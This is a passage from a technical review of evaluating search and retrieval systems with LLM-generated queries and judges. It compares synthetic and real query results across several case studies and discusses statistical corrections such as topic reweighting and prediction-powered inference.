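There are signs of a smaller advantage within the Gemini family. On the 2020 queries, the Gemini 1.5 Flash reranker scored 0.699 with human labels, while a similar reranker built on FLAN-UL2, an older Google model, scored 0.718. With Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge, the Gemini reranker led by 0.937 to 0.909. The formula above gives an affinity of 0.047 for 2020 and 0.034 for 2019. With the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the affinities were 0.035 and 0.006. These differences are small and come from 54 queries for 2020 and 43 for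 2019, but they could change which of two good systems ranks higher.

The same study found no sign that the judge preferred model-written text. The judge's scores for the perfect oracle did not change significantly when Gemini rewrote the passages.

### Changing only the query writer

To isolate the effect of the model that writes the queries, researchers could have two models write queries from the same passages, then compare search systems that differ only in the model they are built on. Suppose a GPT-based system scores 0.02 higher than a Gemini-based one on GPT's queries and 0.02 lower on Gemini's. The 0.04 difference between those gaps would be evidence that synthetic queries favour systems built on related models, and the test wouldn't need any real queries. People should label the results for both sets, so that the only difference between the sets is which model wrote the queries.

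Zhou and colleagues recently came close to testing this when they had Gemini and GPT-4o write tip-of-the-tongue requests for the same 100 Wikipedia pages, then ran keyword, dense and model-based search on them. They report performance comparable to that on the original requests, except that dense search found more of the right pages from the originals. They were checking whether the new requests behaved like the originals, not whether a system did better with queries written by a related model.

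The TREC 2025 tip-of-the-tongue track used the same prompt with Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o, but Arguello and colleagues report the agreement between rankings only for the two models' requests combined. The models also described different things, so even separate results would differ in subject as well as in model. In the multilingual study described earlier, GPT-4o wrote all the synthetic requests, and one of the 27 search systems was based on GPT-4o. The published taus don't show whether that system ranked higher on the synthetic requests than on the real ones.

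The best experiment isolating the effect of which model wrote the text comes from machine translation. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts, which all three models then translated. They measured how many places higher, out of three, each model ranked on its own test than on the other models' tests.

| Average advantage when translating into English | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
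|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrote the texts, and a separate measure scored the translations | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| The model wrote the texts and judged the translations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Each model had a modest advantage on tests it had written, and a larger one when it also judged them. This part of the study used texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, in which the models repeated themselves in distinctive ways. With English texts, the writer's advantage was between −0.05 and 0.08 places. If the same holds for search queries, the advantage to related systems should be small in English and more of a concern in languages the generator writes badly.

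*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) had four model families take turns writing tests in which models look for anomalies in a text, and found no consistent advantage for the writer's family. On tests written by their own family, GPT and Gemini models scored 0.53 and 0.24 points below the other models, while Claude models scored 2.00 points above. This comparison doesn't separate affinity from ability, since a strong family would score above the others whoever wrote the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had the highest accuracy on the tests that GPT and Gemini wrote.

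### Dialect and political lean

A generator that writes like one social group could also favour some systems. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) found gaps in retrieval between queries that differed in dialect or political lean. It used political queries written by a model and other queries altered to include features of African American English. For health questions, it recorded how high a system ranked the doctor's original answer.

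Changing the dialect of a query while keeping its topic separates the effect of wording from that of topic, but the change may introduce oddities into the text. The researchers therefore also tested natural queries, in which dialect and topic vary together, and relied on the agreement between the two tests.

If some systems handle a dialect better than others, text from a generator that never uses it will hide their advantage. The study measured how search systems respond to queries in dialect, but it did not test whether a generator's writing patterns change which system scores best.

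### One model in every role

The evaluation is circular when the same model writes the query, ranks the documents and judges the result. Suppose the model wrongly treats "re-bedding" brake pads as replacing them. It writes a query about re-bedding, ranks pages about new pads first, and marks them as relevant. Its ranking gets a perfect score despite the error, and a system that interpreted the term correctly would score lower.

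In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used real queries to test the case where one model both ranks and judges. Eight rerankers from three families each judged BM25 and all eight rerankers. Every judge tended to score its own rankings highest, followed by those of other rerankers from its family.

A reranker is almost guaranteed to come first when it is also the judge. One of the study's methods used a reranker as a judge by marking every document it scored above a cut-off as relevant. The reranker sorts documents by the same score, so all the relevant documents by those labels are already above all the irrelevant ones, and no other order of the same documents can do better.

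The judges' preference for related rerankers is more informative. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of a reranker called RankLLaMA each ranked itself first and the other second. Of the three families of rerankers, one writes out its reasoning, and judges from the other two rated each other's rerankers well above that family's. All eight rerankers had trained on MS MARCO, so sharing that data wasn't enough to make them agree. The reasoning family also scored lower on human labels, but Meng and colleagues think this is partly because fewer of its results had labels.

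The same judges did well on the usual test, rank correlation with human assessors. The 7-billion-parameter RankLLaMA judge reached a tau of 0.89 when the 2019 track's runs were ranked by average precision. But tau changes little when a judge favours only a few systems. If one run among 31 rises five places, only five of the 465 pairs change order and tau falls by about 0.02. The tau of 0.86 for the TREC 2023 collection with GPT-4's labels therefore doesn't rule out circularity.

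A developer who knows which model will judge the results can also exploit that model. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* describes a TREC submission built to do this, which placed fifth under automatic judging and 28th under human judging.

### Does mixing generators solve the problem?

The usual remedy is to use several generators, so that no single model family benefits. Suppose three generators from different families each write a third of the queries, and each gives systems built on its own family an advantage of 0.06 on the queries it wrote. Each family then gains 0.02 overall, and comparisons among the three are fair. But a keyword system, or one built on a fourth family, gains nothing, which puts it at a disadvantage of 0.02 against all three. The advantages may also be unequal, as they were in the translation study, in which case comparisons among the three are biased too.

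Mixing generators can't remove habits they share, and adding a poor one can make the test worse. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) compared synthetic and human benchmarks for question answering. Using a group of generators sometimes made accuracy on the synthetic questions match accuracy on human questions significantly less well. One generator, GPT-4.1 mini, produced a set of questions so easy that every model scored close to 100%.

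The TREC 2023 figures don't show a benefit from mixing queries from different models either. With GPT-4's labels, tau against the real queries was 0.840 for GPT-4's queries, 0.857 for T5's and 0.857 for both together, but the sets are so small that a difference could easily be missed.

It is more useful to record which model wrote each query and report every system's score separately for each generator, because a pooled average hides when a system leads only on its own family's queries. Xu and colleagues reduced the advantage of the model that wrote the texts by keeping the generated texts that were least alike. GPT's advantage fell to 0.20 places, from 0.24 with a random selection, and Claude's small advantage disappeared.

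Benchmark builders can also avoid testing systems based on models related to the one that wrote the text. For *CoverSynth*, a method for testing search over company documents, Sharma, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write the questions and tested BM25, dense search and agents based on Claude models. No GPT-based system could benefit, but only because none was tested. A program checked that each supporting quotation appeared in its source. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the meaning of its own questions, so a misreading could go undetected.

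On present evidence, the model that judges relevance matters more than the model that writes the text, so human effort is probably best spent on relevance labels. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) suggests making a few labels go further by using one person's labels to train a separate judge for each topic. The judge then follows that person's idea of relevance more closely than a general-purpose model does. Because each judge is still built from a ranking model, the benchmark shouldn't include systems built on the same ranking model.

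## How scores on synthetic queries compare with scores on real ones

Even a benchmark that favours no model family can give every system a different score from the one it would get with real users. Synthetic queries are usually easier than real ones. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* reports that scores in the TREC 2023 data tended to be higher on synthetic queries, and van Elburg and colleagues found that systems consistently did better on synthetic questions than on human ones. But some synthetic sets are harder than real ones, and some are harder for one system and easier for another.

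### A student chatbot in Warsaw

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Filip Kucia and Barbara Gawlik tested the search component of MiNIonek, a chatbot that answers administrative questions at a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology. They generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and PDFs through the default interface of Google's Gemini Notebook. They also asked students in a survey what they had recently needed to know about their studies, and collected 322 different questions from 89 people. The survey elicited these student questions, but the needs behind them were real.

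One synthetic question was "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" Students wrote questions like "Session end date?" and "Timetable?". The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' averaged 6.8, though people may write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot.

Two annotators who knew the faculty's documents looked for the page that answered each of the 322 student questions. They found a single suitable page for only 165, so the student scores cover about half of the questions. The systems used two databases, ChromaDB and Qdrant, with the same embedding model.

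| System | Hit@5, synthetic | Hit@5, students | Hit@1, students | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense search, ChromaDB | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.321 | 0.33 |
| Dense search, Qdrant | 0.849 | 0.545 | 0.315 | 1.57 |
| Hybrid search, Qdrant | 0.896 | 0.527 | 0.321 | 2.70 |
| The most requested pages, whatever the question | 0.233 | 0.545 | 0.253 | – |

All three systems scored about 0.3 to 0.4 lower on the students' questions. The larger size of the synthetic set doesn't explain this. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 synthetic questions each, and hybrid search never scored below 0.824.

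The last row of the table shows the result of giving every student the same five pages without searching. This matched the best system on Hit@5 because so many students wanted the same things. The academic calendar answered a quarter of the 165 questions, and three pages answered 44%, compared with 15% for the three most common pages in the synthetic set. The comparison slightly favors the fixed list, since nobody could have known the five most popular pages before collecting the questions. Search was also better at putting the right page first, with a Hit@1 of about 0.32, compared with 0.25 for always returning the calendar.

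When demand is this concentrated, a fault affecting one page can matter more than a general improvement in search. A system that could never find the academic calendar would lose up to 25 percentage points on the students' questions. The synthetic set had no questions in that category, so the fault would probably have little effect on the system's synthetic score.

### Three questions out of 165

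Kucia and Gawlik conclude that the ranking of systems inverts, because hybrid search was best on the synthetic questions but scored below Qdrant's dense search on the students' questions (0.527 against 0.545). The difference is three questions out of 165. Even if the two systems had agreed on all the others, a three-to-none split would occur by chance a quarter of the time. On Hit@1, hybrid search was ahead by one question.

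Hybrid search found the right page for about 87 more of the 1,851 synthetic questions than Qdrant's dense search did, but this advantage vanished on the 165 student questions. A small advantage on student questions remains possible. If the two systems gave different results on 21 of them, for example, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7 percentage points in favour of dense search to 4 in favour of hybrid.

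In the published figures for the students' questions, hybrid search in Qdrant and dense search in ChromaDB have identical scores on all five measures, although they differ on every measure for the synthetic questions. If keyword matching had added nothing, hybrid search should have matched dense search in Qdrant, not in ChromaDB. The identical scores could be a coincidence, but they are worth checking for a copying error.

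The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on a reversal, because hybrid search took 1.7 times as long as dense search in the same database and brought no measurable benefit to students. The paper also reports a delay eight times that of the fastest system, but most of that difference comes from the change of database.

### An encyclopedia in Denmark

In *The Coverage Illusion*, Zafar Hussain and Kristoffer Nielbo studied a system that answers questions from the roughly 240,000 articles of the Danish National Encyclopedia. The system declines to answer if its search returns no documents. They had queries from production logs, which are better evidence of what users type than a survey.

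The researchers wanted to know how often a language model should rework a query before the search. In one such method, HyDE, the model writes an imaginary answer and the system looks for articles similar to it. HyDE took 96 seconds per query on average, including the time to write the final answer, compared with 37 seconds for ordinary hybrid search.

The researchers compared 1,000 real queries with three synthetic sets of the same size. A typical real query was [human anatomy]. For the first synthetic set, GPT-5.2 wrote questions from encyclopedia articles, many with instructions such as "answer yes or no and briefly justify your answer". To make the other two sets, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each question as a string of keywords, such as [impressionism French painting 19th-century style], and as a natural question.

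A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for relevance and for faithfulness to the sources, and the researchers averaged the two scores. They compared using HyDE on every query with a policy that started with hybrid search and used a language model only if hybrid search found nothing.

| Query set | Average words | Best method reworked the query* | Cheaper policy's score minus HyDE's |
|---|---|---|---|
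| Real | 7.0 | 52% | +0.140 |
| Synthetic, with instructions | 21.5 | 78% | −0.048 |
| Synthetic, keywords | 6.5 | 72% | −0.139 |
| Synthetic, natural questions | 14.4 | 63% | +0.010 |

*Among queries for which the best and worst methods differed by at least 1.5 points.

A developer who tested only on the synthetic keywords would have chosen to rework every query. Real users would then have waited about 31 seconds longer on average and received worse answers. This is much stronger evidence that synthetic queries can lead to the wrong choice than the Warsaw study provides, because the faster policy's advantage on real queries is statistically significant and was measured on 1,000 queries. The result for queries with instructions is in the same direction, but the difference is small (0.048).

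The keyword set also shows that matching the length of real queries isn't enough. Its queries were about as short as real ones, yet they produced the largest error in HyDE's score.

### What it means for a query to need reworking

The paper's best-known comparison is less reliable because its two figures appear to measure different things. Hussain and Nielbo report that synthetic queries suggest over 90% of queries need a language model, while only 27.8% of real queries do. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which hybrid search returned no documents. The figure of over 90% seems to come from the 93–95% of synthetic queries for which a method that reworked the query returned documents. Those include many queries that hybrid search could have handled.

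Counting empty results the same way for every set gives a much smaller gap. Hybrid search returned nothing for 21% to 38% of the synthetic queries, depending on the set, and for 27.8% of the real ones. The table's column on the best method is a fairer comparison, and it does show that synthetic queries exaggerate the need for a language model, by 11 to 26 percentage points.

Defining need by empty results alone also misses searches that return useless documents. Hybrid search returned something for 72.2% of real queries, but the judge rated most of the returned documents relevant for only 56.9% of real queries. By that stricter standard, hybrid search failed on about 43% of them.

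HyDE, which reworks the query, led to a better answer for 19.3% of the 722 real queries for which hybrid search returned documents, a worse one for 21.2% and an equal one for the rest. The worse answers scored an average of two points lower on the five-point scale. Keeping the documents hybrid search finds therefore makes sense, but the 72.2% does not measure how many users got what they needed.

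### Why keyword matching helped different queries

Hybrid search, which adds keyword matching to dense search, helped with synthetic queries in Warsaw and real queries in Denmark. In Denmark, it raised the share of real queries that returned documents from 62.6% to 72.2%. Among queries where the choice of method mattered, hybrid search was best for 22% of real queries but only 5–12% of synthetic ones.

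The documents probably explain much of the difference. A person who types [human anatomy] into an encyclopedia has more or less typed an article's title, which is ideal for keyword matching. A student who types "Timetable?" is searching for a word that could appear on many of a faculty's pages, whereas a long question written from one page is likely to contain several of that page's rarer words.

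The prompts differed too. Hussain and Nielbo told GPT-5.2 not to hint at the answer and to write various types of question, such as questions asking for lists or comparisons. This may have made its wording less like that of the articles. They also gave it real queries as style examples, but its questions were still three times as long as real ones.

Knowing that queries are synthetic is therefore not enough to predict which systems they will favour. Scores on the Danish keyword set were too low for hybrid search, which found documents for about 62% of the synthetic queries compared with 72% of the real ones, and too high for HyDE, which found them for about 95% of the synthetic queries compared with 86% of the real ones.

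### Synthetic questions that are too hard

Benchmarks that report human and synthetic queries separately give more examples of scores that are too low. *LitSearch* (Ajith, Xia and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for finding scientific papers. GPT-4 wrote 351 of its questions from paragraphs that cite a paper, and researchers wrote the other 246 about their own papers. The table gives the percentage of target papers that each system placed in its top five, for questions that only a few papers could answer.

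| System | GPT-4's questions | Authors' questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 38.5 | 62.6 |
| GTR (dense) | 38.5 | 40.8 |
| Instructor (dense) | 48.9 | 55.9 |
| E5 (dense) | 50.4 | 62.6 |
| GritLM (dense) | 67.7 | 82.5 |

The gap between the two sets of questions was largest for BM25, which trailed Instructor by 10 points on GPT-4's questions but led it by 7 on those written by authors. Ajith and colleagues describe GPT-4's questions as harder for every system, whether narrow or broad. But GTR and E5 scored slightly higher on GPT-4's broad questions than on those written by authors. This may be chance, because authors wrote only 35 of these.

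The authors knew what their papers said and tended to reuse the same terms. On average, 43% of the words in their questions appeared in the paper's title or abstract, compared with about 34% for GPT-4's. The researchers had also discarded many of GPT-4's questions for sharing too many words with a target paper's title, including 80% of those based on papers from outside the main collection, which made the remaining synthetic questions harder. Neither set shows what someone who had never seen the paper would type, so we can't tell from this comparison which scores are closer to real use.

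Macé and colleagues published human and synthetic queries about the same corporate sustainability reports. Of 15 models, 13 scored higher on the human queries. One of the exceptions, ColPali v1.3, ranked second on the synthetic queries and twelfth on the human ones. However, the paper lists the synthetic queries as French and the reports as English, so the difference in language may explain some or all of these results.

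Loison and colleagues collected summary-based queries from a model and from people. The model's queries were only slightly harder on average, and they were easier when they called for a comparison (scores of 0.573 against 0.514) or for information from several places (0.398 against 0.378). The type of question can therefore affect whether synthetic queries are too hard.

*WixQA* (Cohen, Burg and colleagues, 2025) compares real questions from customers of the website builder Wix with two synthetic sets. On the same documents, one synthetic set gives higher scores than the real questions and the other gives lower ones. For one set, a language model condensed conversations between customers and a support chatbot into single questions. For the other, GPT-4o wrote one question for each of the company's 6,221 help articles. GPT-4o also scored, from 0 to 1, how much of the information in a reference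 answer appeared in the top five search results.

| | Real questions | Condensed from conversations | One per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in tokens (words or pieces of words) | 19 | 12 | 24 |
| Questions needing more than one article | 27% | 14% | 0% |
| Score with BM25 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Score with E5, a dense model | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

The condensed questions came from real customers' problems, yet they were the hardest. Condensing the conversations may have removed details that would have helped the search. The reference answers the judge used also differed between the sets, which may explain some of the gap.

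The gain from switching from BM25 to the dense model E5 also varied, from 0.02 on the questions written from articles to 0.08 on the real questions and 0.12 on the condensed ones. A company that tested only on the questions written from articles would probably decide that E5 wasn't worth adopting.

### A vendor's more favourable result

The best evidence that synthetic scores can come close to real ones is in *Generative Benchmarking* (Hong, Troynikov and colleagues, 2025), a report from Chroma, the company that makes the ChromaDB database. It used production queries from a support chatbot at Weights & Biases, which makes software for developing AI models. Three of the four authors worked at Chroma and one at Weights & Biases. The report promotes a method for generating benchmarks, so Chroma had an interest in a good result, but it also published its code.

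The researchers first had Claude 3.5 Sonnet remove documents that users were unlikely to ask about, such as funding announcements, which left 8,490 of the 13,319 documents. Claude then wrote one query for each remaining document. The prompt described the chatbot's purpose and included real queries as examples. The researchers compared the results with 560 real queries they had matched to documents by hand.

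| Embedding model | Recall@10, real | Recall@10, synthetic | nDCG@10, real | nDCG@10, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.439 | 0.530 | 0.282 | 0.397 |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 0.511 | 0.532 | 0.341 | 0.389 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.552 | 0.602 | 0.356 | 0.454 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.670 | 0.679 | 0.402 | 0.512 |

Each query had one matching document, so Recall@10 is the same as Hit@10 here. By this measure, the four models scored 0.01 to 0.09 higher on synthetic queries than on real ones, and their ranking was the same on both. These gaps are all far smaller than those in Warsaw.

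The nDCG scores agree less well than Hong and colleagues suggest when they say that the metrics closely match. Every model scored 0.05 to 0.12 higher on synthetic queries than on real ones, and the smallest OpenAI model's score was 41% too high. A buyer who required an nDCG of 0.45 would accept two of the models on the synthetic scores and none on the real ones. The smallest OpenAI model and Jina's also swapped ranks. Hong and colleagues play down the swap because the two models' scores were close, but they were close only on synthetic queries, and Jina's model led by 0.06 on real ones.

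How the researchers weighted the real queries may also have helped. They grouped similar queries and gave more weight to larger groups, while a query that fitted no group counted a tenth as much as one in an average group. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about unusual requests, which might be the hardest to imitate.

Queries that Claude wrote without the description and examples also ranked the models similarly, but the models' scores on them were further above the scores on real queries, so the real text contributed to the method's success. The Danish generator also had real examples but produced queries unlike them, so examples alone don't guarantee a good match. Filtering the documents, or asking for a style close to the examples, may have mattered just as much.

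### Separating wording from topic

Synthetic queries can differ from real ones in wording, topic and difficulty, and in most studies all three differ at once. The Danish sets come closest to isolating wording, because all three sets started from the same 1,000 questions. Rewording changed the share of queries for which hybrid search returned documents from 62% to as much as 79%. The share for real queries was 72%, so a change of style can be enough to turn an underestimate into an overestimate. The rewording may also have removed some content, especially from the keyword versions.

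To see the effect of topics, suppose a university's search system handles questions about forms better than questions about deadlines, and that real users' wording makes both a little harder.

| Topic | Share of synthetic questions | Share of real questions | Found, synthetic wording | Found, real wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 20% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Forms | 80% | 20% | 90% | 80% |

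The system scores 0.82 on the synthetic questions and 0.48 on the real ones. If the synthetic questions had the same mix of topics as the real ones, the score would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. The mix of topics therefore accounts for 0.24 of the 0.34 gap. Wording accounts for the remaining 0.10, so asking the generator to write more naturally would close less than a third of the gap.

In Warsaw, the students' questions and the synthetic ones differed a great deal in topic. Class schedules made up 27% of the students' questions but 8% of the synthetic ones, while internships made up 2% and 10%. The gap in scores remained within six of the seven largest shared categories, so topics can't fully explain it. The exception was class schedules, where the students' short questions easily matched the main schedule page and the synthetic ones were needlessly complicated.

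Writing one question per document almost guarantees a mix of question types that doesn't match the real one. About a third of Wix's help articles are about features that the company may not offer yet, and the prompt for those articles specified a question about whether Wix supports the feature. About a third of the synthetic questions are therefore about possibly missing features, regardless of how often customers ask about them. The method also excludes questions that need several articles to answer, which made up 27% of the real ones.

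Some of the gap may come from the labels rather than the queries. In Warsaw, as in known-item search, only one page counted as correct, but a short question such as "Timetable?" could have several useful answers. A detailed question written from a single page is less likely to have several. Missing relevance labels can instead make synthetic queries look harder than they are, as they did for the UQV100 variants.

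### Questions with no answer in the collection

A generator that writes from a document produces questions that the document answers. Real users don't know what a collection contains, and they often ask for things that aren't there. In Warsaw, no single page answered 157 of the 322 student questions. Some of these depended on the student's own circumstances or on live information, and others were too vague to match to one page. Among the most popular topics, the annotators found a page for only 47% of questions about class schedules and 30% of those about syllabuses and optional courses.

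Leaving these questions out makes even the score on real queries too high. The best system found the right page for 90 of the 165 questions that had one, which is 28% of everything the students asked. The other 157 need different responses, such as a request to clarify a vague question or live data for a question about today's timetable. A test that only checks whether the system finds the right page can't measure these responses.

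The other studies mostly leave such questions out too. Hong and colleagues found no matching document for 133 of 693 production queries and excluded those 133 from the scores. Van Elburg and colleagues used only answerable questions, and for one of the two company chatbots, an expert had first picked out the relevant and sensible ones. Real queries filtered in this way are closer to synthetic ones than the full traffic is, so these studies probably understate the gap.

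The Danish study kept its real queries whether or not the encyclopedia could answer them, but it gave an empty search result the lowest mark, 1, even if no article on the subject existed. A system that retrieved an irrelevant article and then replied that the article didn't contain the answer could have received a 5 for faithfulness and a 1 for relevance, for an average of 3. This scoring favours methods that always return something, and it matters most for real queries, because every synthetic query had a corresponding article.

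Suppose one chatbot answers every question, while a second declines 80% of the questions its documents can't answer and mistakenly declines 5% of those they can. The second looks slightly worse on a synthetic set, because the documents answer every question there and declining is always a mistake. If half of real questions have no answer in the documents, the first chatbot gives 50 unsupported answers per 100 questions and the second gives 10.

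## Correcting a synthetic benchmark with a small real sample

A team with thousands of synthetic queries and a few hundred real ones can use the real queries to correct the mix of topics in the synthetic set. Alternatively, it can start from the score on the real queries and use the synthetic ones to make that score more precise. Neither method helps much in deciding which of two similar systems is better, because that takes more real queries than most teams collect.

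### Reweighting to the real mix of topics

To reweight a benchmark, the team scores a system on each topic, multiplies each score by that topic's share of real queries and adds up the results. Suppose a bicycle repair site has a generator write the same number of questions about every page. Half the pages are about frames, so half the generated questions are too, but most users ask about brakes. Reweighting makes the score on brake questions count most.

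| Topic | Share of synthetic queries | Share of real queries | System A, Hit@5 | System B, Hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 20% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Gears | 30% | 30% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Frames | 50% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| All, synthetic mix | | | 0.835 | 0.815 |
| All, real mix | | | 0.695 | 0.775 |

System A scores higher than System B on the synthetic mix of topics, but B leads by 0.08 on the real mix. The correction takes little work because someone only has to sort the real queries by topic, without judging any search results. With 200 real queries, the uncertainty in the topic shares would change B's lead by only about 0.01 in either direction.

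Reweighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise. Each brake question counts three times and each frame question a fifth of a time, so 1,000 synthetic queries give about the same precision as 470 written in the right proportions. The site can fix this by generating more questions about brakes.

The mix of questions also affects the results of language model tests. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that when the questions were resampled in different ways, a model's accuracy varied over an average range of 3.4 percentage points in English and 5.0 in Korean, and different models were selected. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends weighting each subject by its share in usage logs. Without logs, it suggests reporting how much error rates vary between subjects, which at least shows how sensitive the overall score is to the mix.

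The same calculation can correct for a filter that changes the mix of prompts. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote test prompts in different styles and kept only the versions that passed a check on their meaning. Easy questions could pass more often than hard ones, so the researchers grouped the prompts by difficulty and weighted each group by its share before filtering.

### What reweighting leaves wrong

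Even with the right mix of topics, the synthetic score is still off by

Σ (real share of topic) × (score on real queries − score on synthetic queries)

where the sum runs over the topics. If real users' wording lowers System B's score on brake questions from 0.75 to 0.55, the reweighted score is still 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 too high. Changing the weights can't reveal this, because every score in the calculation comes from synthetic wording.

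*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) makes the same distinction for simulated consumers, between simulating the wrong mix of people and giving inaccurate answers on their behalf. If a simulated panel contains too many young urban shoppers, a company can give them less weight, but the forecast will still be wrong if the model also exaggerates how keen those shoppers are to buy.

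Reweighting also needs some synthetic queries on every topic. In Warsaw, 7.5% of the students' questions were about the academic calendar and none of the synthetic ones were, so a reweighted score could be off by up to 7.5 percentage points from that omission alone. Generating more questions the same way would probably not have helped. Kucia and Gawlik found that random samples of 165 synthetic questions already covered 93% of the categories that all 1,851 covered, so the extra questions reached more pages but very few new kinds of need. Someone has to notice the missing topic in the real queries and write a prompt for it, and do the same for questions that the collection can't answer.

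### Giving each real query a synthetic twin

A control variate is an easy-to-obtain measurement that tends to rise and fall with one that is harder to obtain. Here the harder measurement is a system's score on a real query, and the easier one is its score on a synthetic query for the same need, called the real query's twin. The generator must write the twins exactly as it writes the large synthetic set. For example, if it writes the large set from target documents, someone must first find the target document for each real query.

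The team then runs the system on the real queries, their twins and the large set, and calculates

estimated real score = (mean on real queries) + λ × (mean on the large synthetic set − mean on the twins)

Suppose a system's mean nDCG@10 is 0.50 on the real queries, 0.80 on their synthetic twins and 0.85 on the large synthetic set. The twins' lower score suggests that the real sample happened to contain slightly harder needs than usual. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is 0.50 + 0.6 × (0.85 − 0.80) = 0.53. The synthetic queries are much too easy, but this raises both synthetic means, so the effect largely cancels out in the subtraction.

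Prediction-powered inference is a family of methods that use a small real sample to correct estimates from synthetic data, usually by combining a few human labels with many labels from a model. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a weight, λ, that adapts these methods to the quality of the model's labels. Setting λ to 0 ignores the synthetic data, and setting it to 1 applies the full correction. Mani, Xu and colleagues point out in *No Free Lunch* (2025) that survey statisticians have long used equivalent estimators.

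When the large set is very large, the best λ is r × (standard deviation of real scores / standard deviation of twin scores), where r is the correlation between real and twin scores. This λ reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction r², so 100 real queries are as informative as 100/(1 − 0.36) ≈ 156 when r is 0.6, and as about 110 when r is 0.3. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) describes the same r² as the share of human annotation that a team can save.

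The gain also depends on the size of the large set. If it contains only 100 queries besides the twins, a correlation of 0.6 makes 100 real queries worth about 122. With no extra queries, there is no gain, as *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) explains for an earlier version of the method.

### Easy twins and small samples

Hit@5 limits the gain further, because two yes-or-no measures with different success rates can't be perfectly correlated. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for the limit. If a system succeeds on 50% of the real queries and 80% of the twins, the correlation can't exceed 0.5, so 100 real queries are worth at most 133. If it succeeds on 95% of the twins, the limit is 0.23 and the 100 real queries are worth at most 106. When the system succeeds on nearly every twin, the twins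 give very little information about which real queries are hard. This is a good reason to make the synthetic queries harder or to use a graded measure such as nDCG.

With few real queries, the correction can do more harm than good, because the team has to estimate λ from those same queries. Mani and colleagues show that for normally distributed scores, the correlation must exceed 1/√(n − 2) for the correction to help, where n is the number of real queries. The threshold is about 0.10 for 100 queries and 0.24 for 20.

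Using the same queries to choose λ and calculate the estimate also tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. The usual remedy is to choose λ on one half of the real queries, apply it to the other half, swap the halves and average the two results. This raises the thresholds to about 0.14 and 0.35.

### Needs from the same population

The method assumes that the twins and the large synthetic set cover the same population of needs. The twins' needs come from real users, whereas the needs in a set with one question per page come from the collection. If the large set scores 0.85 only because it has more questions on easy topics, the real sample was not unusually hard and the correct estimate is still 0.50. The extra 0.03 is then an error, and generating more synthetic queries would make the team more confident in it without reducing it.

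Reweighting the large set by topic before applying the correction removes part of this error, but needs can still differ within a topic. Generating the large set from a broad record of real needs would be better. However, anyone with such a record often has the real queries too, so the method is less useful than it first appears. It makes most sense when the record takes another form, such as notes from support calls, or when the real queries exist but nobody has found the right documents for them.

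The closest published method, from *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (Byun, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), also starts from real texts. It is meant for studies in computational social science and uses a model to write each synthetic text from one real text, both for the few texts that people have labelled and for the many unlabelled ones. The two groups therefore come from the same population, and each synthetic text's results can correlate with those of its original.

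A correction that works overall can still make the estimate worse for some users. Tigre and Souto cite survey research in which correcting the population average increased the error for women by 58.5%. A search team that cares about novices or second-language speakers would need enough real queries from each group to check that group's estimate separately.

### Published uses correct the judgements

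Retrieval researchers have used prediction-powered inference to correct relevance judgements made by a model. The two main examples used real queries, so they don't show how well twins would work.

In *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I*, Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024) were, to their knowledge, the first to apply this method to retrieval. They estimated BM25's score on two TREC collections from a few queries with human labels and many with labels from a language model. On one collection, the method needed fewer than 20 human-labelled queries for its 95% intervals to contain the true score as often as they should, whereas the standard method needed at least 40. But its intervals were wider than the standard ones on that collection and about the same width on the other.

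*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) combined 30 human-labelled shopping queries with 60,000 judged by Claude 3 Sonnet. This reduced the standard error of a precision score from 4.45 with the human labels alone to 3.50, equivalent to using about 48 human-labelled queries. Using only 3,000 model-judged queries worked almost as well. Divekar lists synthetic text only as a direction for future work.

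*ARES* (2023), a method for evaluating systems that write answers from retrieved documents, does use synthetic queries, but to train the models that act as judges. Its statistical correction again corrects for the judges' errors. Twin queries are a natural extension of this work, but their value in retrieval will depend on correlations that these studies did not measure.

### Borrowing the gap from earlier benchmarks

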